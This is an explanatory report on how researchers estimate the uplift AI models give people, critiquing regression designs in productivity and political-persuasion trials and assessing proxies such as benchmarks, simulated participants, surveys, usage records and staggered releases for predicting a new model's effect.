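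The quality results suggest that the problem is real. On tasks that needed no tools, the average grade was 3.52 out of 7 without AI and 4.34 with it. In the release-date regression, which includes the people without AI, grades rose by 0.032 points a month (p < 0.01). The compute regression, which leaves them out, shows no improvement. In the three-model example, a single jump of 0.82 points followed by no progress would give a slope of 0.027 a month, close to the published figure. This isn't proof, because newer models may have improved in ways that compute doesn't capture.

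Adding one term to the regression would solve the problem:

$$\log T = \alpha + \gamma A + \beta m$$

Here $A$ is 1 for people with any AI and 0 for people without it. The coefficient $\gamma$ captures the effect of having AI, so $\beta$ depends only on differences between models. In the three-model example, $\beta$ would be zero. Dropping the control group would also isolate the differences between models. Merali reports neither analysis for release date, so the 8% is better read as a mixture of the effects of having AI and having a newer model than as the yearly benefit of better models.

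The standard errors are probably also too small, because the regression treats the roughly 24 people who used each model as independent. If one model happens to suit the tasks unusually well, everyone assigned to it benefits, and recruiting more people for it wouldn't average out that advantage. In this sense, a trend across 13 models is based on 13 data points, however many people take part.

### Better models and flat quality

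Merali also had 11 models do the tool-free tasks alone. Their grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the strongest models averaged over 6 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. The 95% interval for their gain per tenfold increase in compute was about −0.33 to 0.27 points, which excludes the 0.51-point gain of the models alone.

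People improved the weaker models' drafts, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but made the strongest models' work worse. Merali concludes that people can improve only output that is slightly better than their own, and that they pull much better output back towards their own level. That can't be true of every kind of work, since the translators' grades rose with compute.

It may not stay true of consultants and managers either. The participants rated their familiarity with AI tools at 3.62 out of 5, and all of them took part at about the same time. The experiment therefore measures how better models affect the work of people with 2025 levels of skill in using AI. If users later learn when to leave a good draft alone, the quality of assisted work could rise without any change in the models. A trial at one date can't detect that change, or show how older models affected the work of the less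 practised people who used them when they were new.

AI helped less on tasks that needed tools. Access to any model raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on tool-free tasks and by $0.34 a minute on multi-step tasks that used outside software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The difference was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043).

It is less clear that newer models brought smaller *improvements* on tasks that needed tools. In the basic regressions, time fell by 10.7% a year on tool-free tasks and 4.8% a year on tasks that needed tools. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds changes these figures to about 10.5% and 9.6%. Both sets of estimates include the people who worked without AI.

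The interface probably held the newer models back. Participants used a website that accepted and returned only text, and the models couldn't operate other software. These restrictions were the same for every model, but they removed abilities that recent models had and early ones lacked. Merali acknowledges that the design may underestimate current AI, particularly on tasks that need tools. The slope therefore describes progress in the text chatbots produce, and an employer choosing between complete products could see a larger difference.

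### Persuasion experiments with thousands of people

Researchers studying political persuasion have tested many models on one sample of participants, at a much larger scale. Their experiments measure how much people's opinions change rather than uplift in human performance, but the researchers face the same problem of comparing models.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans in five weeks. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy issues. Participants read one message from a model, one from a human, or no message, and then rated their agreement with the policy on a 100-point scale. The researchers grouped the models by size and gave each group an equal share of the participants who read AI messages, so each of the two largest models had roughly 2,400 readers, while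 each of the 14 smallest had about 350.

Commercial models differ in much more than size, so the team trained 22 open-weight models to follow instructions using the same 10,000 examples. It first estimated each message's effect by comparing it with the control group, then fitted a line relating those effects to model size. The control group sets the zero point for every model but isn't a point on the line, which avoids the month-zero problem. The analysis also allowed for differences between models of the same size, and individual models typically fell about 1 percentage point from the line.

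A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points.

The same research group then moved from single messages to conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The team again started by estimating each model's effect against a control group. When it combined the experiments, it let each have its own overall level, so the slope came from comparing models within the same experiment.

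| Models | Change in persuasion per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open-weight models with identical further training | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own further training | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Compute predicted persuasion well when the researchers controlled the rest of the training, but poorly among the finished products people use. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the team assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasion when compared directly. Based on the trend across all models, a gain that large would take about 160 times more compute. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5, which is thought to be considerably larger.

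Such differences would be hard to detect by comparing separate studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared effects from five studies using GPT-3 models, four using GPT-4 models and three using Claude models, and found no significant difference between the families (p = 0.596). Because the studies were few and differed in participants and topics, the result is weak evidence about whether the models are equally persuasive.

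Even within one sample, the ranking of the models can depend on their instructions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly gave four chatbots either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to use facts and evidence. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added, compared with a placebo, to the share of people who took the side it argued for.

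| | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

GPT-4.1 ranked second with the plain instruction and last with the other. Each figure has a standard error of just over 1 point, so most of the gaps could be due to chance, but GPT-4.1's drop is hard to explain that way. If a team had tried only one instruction, its ranking would have partly reflected the wording it chose.

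Limits on how a model replies can matter as much. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made some of their AI persuaders write at human speed and length. This reduced those persuaders' effect by 4.2 points, more than the 2025 line predicts for a hundredfold cut in compute.

Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows how a shared sample avoids the need to correct for differences between participants. On one of its two issues, a technical fault blanked out the video meant to measure a human campaigner's effect. The team substituted a result from an earlier study in a similar setting, where the human effect was 9.7 points. Reweighting that result to match the new participants reduced it to 5.9 points. The team could compare the four chatbots with one another without this correction.

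### Extending the line to unreleased models

Merali extrapolates the trend, assuming that task time will keep falling by 8% a year and starting from an estimate that AI already makes workers 81% more productive. After five years, tasks would take 66% (0.92⁵) of the time they take with current models, and workers with AI would be 175% more productive than workers without it. Merali treats that 175% gain as the average for the decade and calculates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20%.

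Uncertainty about the slope alone widens that estimate to between 10% and 35%. The calculation also double-counts part of the benefit, because the 81% includes the jump from no AI to some AI, and the month-zero coding puts some of that jump into the 8% slope as well. The 81% is also too high as an average. It divides a gain of $0.56 a minute by the regression's baseline of $0.69, which applies to one reference profession and task. People without AI averaged $0.98, so the average gain was about 57%.

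Even an accurate slope may not hold for models larger than those tested. In the 2024 persuasion experiment, the larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for both, size no longer predicted persuasion significantly. The largest models already did both perfectly, so the team expected little further gain from scale for single messages. If the two largest models had 300 billion parameters, as the team assumed, the slope would imply a 4.7-point advantage over a model with 7 billion. But neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model of that size.

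That ceiling applied to one format, since every participant in the experiment had read a single message. The following year, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written. A forecast from the earlier line would not have included that gain.

A trial of many models also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues launched their first experiment in August 2025 with the most advanced models then available, but a new generation appeared soon afterwards, and they ran a second experiment in November with another 6,157 people. Grok 4 was in both and could have served as a bridging group, but in August the chatbots argued for one fixed position on each issue, while in November they argued against whatever the participant already believed. A change in Grok 4's effect would therefore combine drift with the effect of the new assignment,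 and couldn't be used on its own to put the two generations on one scale.

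## Estimating a new model's effect without a new trial

Developers often release a new model before researchers can publish a trial of earlier ones. Anyone making a decision about the newest model must then do so without human results or use a proxy, a cheaper measurement used to predict what a human uplift study would find. Possible proxies include automated benchmarks, the model's score when it works alone, simulated participants, surveys and records of how people use AI.

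### What makes a proxy valid

Researchers use past models to learn how a proxy relates to human results, then assume that relation holds for the next model. Medical researchers make the same assumption when they judge a drug by a laboratory measurement rather than by how patients fare. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify state this assumption formally in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026). They ask when a language model's predictions could replace real users in A/B tests, which randomly show people one of two versions of a product.

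Let $W$ be the version a person gets, $X$ the person's traits, $S$ the proxy and $Y$ the human result. The first condition, surrogacy, is

$$Y \perp W \mid X, S$$

The first condition is that, once a person's traits $X$ and the proxy $S$ are known, knowing which version the person got adds no information about the result $Y$. The second condition, comparability, is that $S$ and $X$ predict $Y$ in the new experiment exactly as they did in the old data.

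A benchmark would fail the first condition if two models had the same score but one helped people more because it explained its answers better. It would fail the second if users became more skilled, so that a model scoring 60 gave them more uplift in 2026 than in 2024.

Researchers can check these conditions on past models but can't prove them for an untested one. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark, and trials find uplifts of 10, 15 and 20 percentage points. A straight line through these results predicts an uplift of 30 points for a new model that scores 80. But the results fit equally well with people getting no benefit from improvements beyond a score of 60, in which case the new model's uplift would be 20 points. A team can leave out one old trial and check whether the proxy predicts its result. A bad miss is a reason to reject the proxy, but a success shows only that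 it worked for that model. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new kinds of product, where a proxy would be most valuable, because these products differ most from anything in the old data.

### How strong the relation has to be

Developers usually validate a benchmark by showing that its automatic grader agrees with human graders, or that it ranks models as people do. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that neither check is enough, because a company deciding whether to release a change needs to know whether *changes* in the benchmark score predict *changes* in human results. Schultzberg proves that a proxy can satisfy surrogacy perfectly within every past trial and still give no information about which changes help people.

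If both kinds of change follow a normal distribution, the best prediction of the human effect from a benchmark change of $x$ is

$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS} + \sigma_S^2}\,(x - \mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average past changes in the benchmark and the human result, $\Omega_{SY}$ is their covariance, $\Omega_{SS}$ is the variance of the true benchmark changes, and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the noise in measuring one of those changes. More noise makes the slope flatter, so the prediction stays closer to $\mu_Y$.

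Schultzberg gives an invented example of a company with a customer-support chatbot, whose benchmark explains 60% of the variation in the human effect, which would make it a very good proxy. For a benchmark gain of $x$ points, the predicted human effect is $m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093(x - 0.5)$ points, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points around the prediction. To have at most a 5% risk of releasing a useless or harmful change, the company needs a predicted effect of at least 0.36 points, which takes a benchmark gain of at least 3.8 points. About 7% of changes would achieve that. Another 3% would look bad enough to abandon, and the company would have to test the remaining 90% on people.

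He also applied the method to real data from 183 headline changes on the news site Upworthy. The proxy predicted their effects so weakly that the rule required a human test for every change.

Noise can also make a proxy look worse than it is. In the chatbot example, noise in the benchmark and in the human tests reduces the share of variation the benchmark appears to explain from 60% to 24%. Uplift trials are small and noisy, so even a useful benchmark may correlate only weakly with measured uplift, which makes its usefulness hard to establish.

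### Benchmarks calibrated against trials

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting the uplift ratio $U$ from a model's scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$ on several benchmarks:

$$U = \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Researchers would estimate the weights $\beta$ from models that have already had human trials, then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold. Each field would have its own benchmarks, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological risk and exploit-writing for cybersecurity. The team has proposed this method but hasn't fitted the equation to data.

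The team's list of public evaluations suggests that the equation would be hard to fit. It includes three uplift ratios for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Two are for planning how to acquire a biological weapon (2.1 in one Anthropic report and 1.5 in a later one), and the third is for reconstructing a virus (1.32). The model's benchmark scores would be the same in all three cases, so the equation would predict the same uplift. The differences must come from the task, the participants, the control group or chance, none of which the equation includes.

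Few tasks have enough trials to fit a separate equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. For reconstructing a virus, the list has ratios for three models, and an equation with three benchmarks can fit three results exactly, whatever the benchmarks measure. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Users of Opus 4.6, the next model in that series, did worse than users of Opus 4.5, but the model itself scored lower on some biology tests and higher on others. Whether a team predicted a rise or a fall in uplift would have depended on which tests it used.

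Vaccaro and colleagues face a related problem, because researchers can't ask people to build a weapon and have to set a safe task that resembles it. As an example, they suggest requiring scores on the safe task to explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks that weren't used to fit the prediction. At exactly 25%, the typical prediction error would be only 13% smaller than from always guessing the average, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.87$.

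A benchmark of written questions would probably also predict results on computer-based tasks better than results in a laboratory, where AI has helped beginners much less.

### The model working alone

A team can also give the trial's task to the model and have the same graders mark its work. This costs far less than a trial and removes the difference in tasks. In Anthropic's virology trial, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures working alone, and people using it averaged 4.3.

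The two figures are close, but they come from one model. A team needs both figures for several models to know whether the model's own score predicts *improvement*. Other studies suggest it may not. Doctors using GPT-4 scored well below the model alone. In Merali's 2025 experiment, stronger models did much better alone, but consultants and managers did work of about the same quality whichever model they had. A forecast based on the models' own scores would have predicted an improvement in their work that didn't happen.

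This proxy should work best when people mostly pass on what the model wrote. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study test the model alone, people alone, and people with the model, partly to find out how often this happens. If studies did so routinely, researchers could see whether the gap between a model's score and its users' scores stays stable across model generations. This comparison isn't possible for hands-on laboratory work, where a chatbot has no score of its own.

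### Simulated participants

Simulated participants are language models instructed to behave like people. Paskov and colleagues report that Expert L suggested using them in pilot studies, where they could cheaply reveal unclear instructions or ways to cheat. Paskov and colleagues caution that simulated participants may behave differently from people, so researchers should use them only to help design a study.

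Persson and colleagues tested how far such simulations can replace people, using thousands of Upworthy's headline experiments. They asked GPT-4o mini how likely a typical reader was to click on each headline. Its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect, so a headline that raised clicks by 10 points would appear to raise them by about 4. A linear correction still missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors. More flexible machine-learning corrections matched the human result to within the margin of error.

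Spotify's plain-language account of the work, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, calls headline testing a near-ideal case. Headlines are short, the outcome is a click, and there were thousands of similar experiments to learn from. There are only dozens of human uplift studies, and they measure much more complicated behaviour. Spotify also warns that a correction may stop working within six months because providers update and replace the models used for simulation.

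Simulating an uplift study would have an added difficulty because the control group is supposed to know little about the subject, while the model simulating it may know a great deal. Telling the model to act like a beginner may not hide that knowledge realistically.

A simulation can match people's answers well overall and still get a comparison backwards. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, tried to predict how demanding people find a task, as measured by the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire with six scales from 0 to 100. They gave each of 162 people one of three kinds of task: writing emails, shopping on a website, or questioning a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did a plain version, a more complex one and a badly presented one. Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro then did the same tasks and filled in the same questionnaire.

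The team got the best results when it told agents to imagine themselves as human and had them carry out the task before rating it. On the chatbot task, these agents' ratings correlated with people's at 0.834. The table shows average total workload, out of 600.

| Task | Rated by | Plain | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email | Agents | 57 | 92 | 112 |
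| Website | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Website | Agents | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Agents | 102 | 138 | 133 |

The agents correctly found both altered versions harder than the plain one in all three tasks. But in the email and website tasks, they ranked the two altered versions in the opposite order from people. The reversal is clear only for the website task, because people's ratings of the two altered email versions differed by just 9 points, which could be chance. The team repeated the email task with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 and found the same reversal, but didn't test those models on the website task.

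The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because Kuo and colleagues calculated it across all six scales as well as all the versions. An agent could achieve a high correlation just by knowing that writing an email takes more mental than physical effort. Rescaling the agents' scores linearly to match people's wouldn't correct their order, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which scores are higher.

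The experiment measured workload, not uplift, but comparing two AI models poses much the same problem as comparing the two altered websites. Agents might correctly predict that both models help people more than a search engine does and still be wrong about which of the two models helps more.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys don't require simulating people or making anyone work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. On three questions about the *value* of their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

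Gains in speed and value differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them easy. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in one hour when it would have taken ten hours without AI. That is a tenfold gain in speed, but she wouldn't have spent ten hours on it, so the gain in value is much smaller.

METR found several reasons to doubt the answers. It examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two, and is confident that both exaggerated. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly matching answers but didn't. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

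Exaggeration matters less for comparing models over time if it stays constant. Respondents' value estimates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, an increase of 54%. If they overstated the multiplier by half both times, the true values would be 0.87 and 1.33, and the increase would still be 54%. But if their exaggeration grew from 30% to 60% as AI became more popular, the true values would be 1 and 1.25, an increase of only 25%. The survey data aren't enough to distinguish these cases, partly because people gave both estimates in 2026 and had to remember the first year.

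METR wants to survey the same people again, which would replace some of these memories with answers given at the time. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who might judge the gains more objectively.

### What usage records show at one company

Records of people's actual work don't depend on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a company's code, which colleagues review and merge if they accept it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer publicly announced a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

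The company reached its target in the tenth month, but the size of the gain depends on the measure.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| All pull requests at the company | 3.1 times |
| Merged pull requests per engineer (the company's target) | 2.31 times |
| Pull requests written per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Estimated effect of AI on a developer's pull requests | 1.46 times |

The first three rows compare April 2026 with early 2025, so they also reflect everything else that changed at the company. The last row is the team's main estimate of AI's own contribution. The team had no randomized control group, so it took the ratio of each developer's output after starting to use AI to their output before, and divided it by the same ratio for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 20%,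 the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2, or 1.25 times.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI the developer's output would have changed as much as the colleagues' did. But developers chose when to start, and someone who adopted AI during a burst of enthusiasm might have produced more anyway. In two stricter versions of the analysis, the estimated average effect of starting to use AI was to multiply output by only about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither estimate is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these versions understate an effect that grows with use. They claim strong evidence that adopting AI and continuing to use it raises output, but they don't claim to know precisely how much.

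They also call pull requests only a proxy for productivity. They found little sign that developers had gamed the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though that measure misses many defects.

Three new Claude models came out during the study, and the team tried to estimate the effect of each. As a check, it added an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The invented release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more each month, so output rose after any date the team picked. The team couldn't tell from the records which model each developer used, and it doubts that knowing this would have solved the problem, because people switched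 models gradually while also using AI more. The study is therefore good evidence about AI use at one company but can't show whether one model helped more than another.

### Staggered releases

Researchers could use a staggered release to separate a new model's effect from the general rise in AI use. Expert B told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release products in phases because they can't give them to everybody at once, and that this makes experiments cheap. If server capacity or geography determines who gets the model first, researchers can treat the release as a natural experiment, in which access is assigned roughly as if at random.

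Suppose a company gives a new model to one region in March and to another in May. In February, when both have the old model, users in the first region complete 40% of their tasks and users in the second complete 44%. In April the figures are 52% and 47%. The first region improved by 12 percentage points and the second by 3, so researchers would attribute 9 points to the new model. The original gap between the regions doesn't matter, but a local event in March, such as a training campaign, could distort the result.

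The comparison is weaker if the company gives the model first to its most eager customers, who may already be improving faster than others. The company could avoid this by choosing the order of access at random, which would make the release a randomized trial.

Staggered releases compare the new model with the old one, not with working without AI. They also need the company's cooperation and produce results only after some people have the model, so they are of little use for deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Ordinary usage data also wouldn't show how many people the model could help to make a weapon.

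### METR's alternatives to its own design

METR listed six alternatives in February 2026, after many programmers refused to work without AI in its second experiment. METR's survey of technical workers is an example of the third option in the table. METR itself named a weakness only for questionnaires and assignment by developer.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Miss benefits that take months to appear |
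| Data on ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | No randomized control group |
| Questionnaires | Cheap and quick | People misjudge what they would have done without AI |
| Fixed tasks | Programmers can't hold tasks back | The work may be unfamiliar and less realistic |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Need no human participants | Don't measure what people do with AI |
| Assignment by developer | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | More people refuse to join, and results are less precise |

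The records that He and colleagues studied suggest that a short trial could miss most of AI's effect. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the estimated gain came as they used it more. Greater use may not have caused that later gain, since productive developers also use AI more, but a trial lasting a few days could not detect it.

Fixed tasks would be a return to an older design. METR had deliberately let programmers choose their own work, and its first experiment found that AI slowed them down on projects they knew extremely well. Assigning everyone the same unfamiliar task could produce a different result even if the AI hadn't changed.

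If each programmer is assigned to use AI for every task or for none, the study can't compare the same person's work with and without AI. Suppose 57 programmers, as many as in METR's second experiment, are split into groups of 28 and 29. Suppose also that a programmer one standard deviation slower than average takes 1.65 times as long on every task. If AI had no effect, the estimate could range by chance from a 23% saving to a 30% slowdown, however many tasks each person completed. Data on the programmers' past speed would narrow that range, but more people would probably refuse to join if they risked losing AI for the whole study.

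### Applying old evidence to a new model

Developers already use proxies to decide which models need human trials, as Anthropic did when it skipped trials for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. This is a less demanding use of a benchmark than the equation from Vaccaro and colleagues, because the benchmark only has to show that the new model is no better than the old one. Even so, a model with a slightly lower score could help people more if its answers were easier to follow.

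The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, uses similar reasoning. For a given risk, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if it foresees no materially different ways harm could occur, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk. The company then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. The rule doesn't let a company estimate a more capable model's uplift by extending a trend.

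Relying on a proxy also removes the data that could show when the proxy stops working. If a developer runs human trials only on models with high benchmark scores, it will never learn that a low-scoring model gave people unexpected help. Schultzberg recommends audits, in which a company runs human tests on a random selection of the changes it would otherwise have approved without them. If a developer gave each low-scoring model a one-in-four chance of a human trial, there would still be about a one-in-three chance (0.75⁴) that four in a row went untested. Each audit would also need enough participants to detect unexpected uplift.
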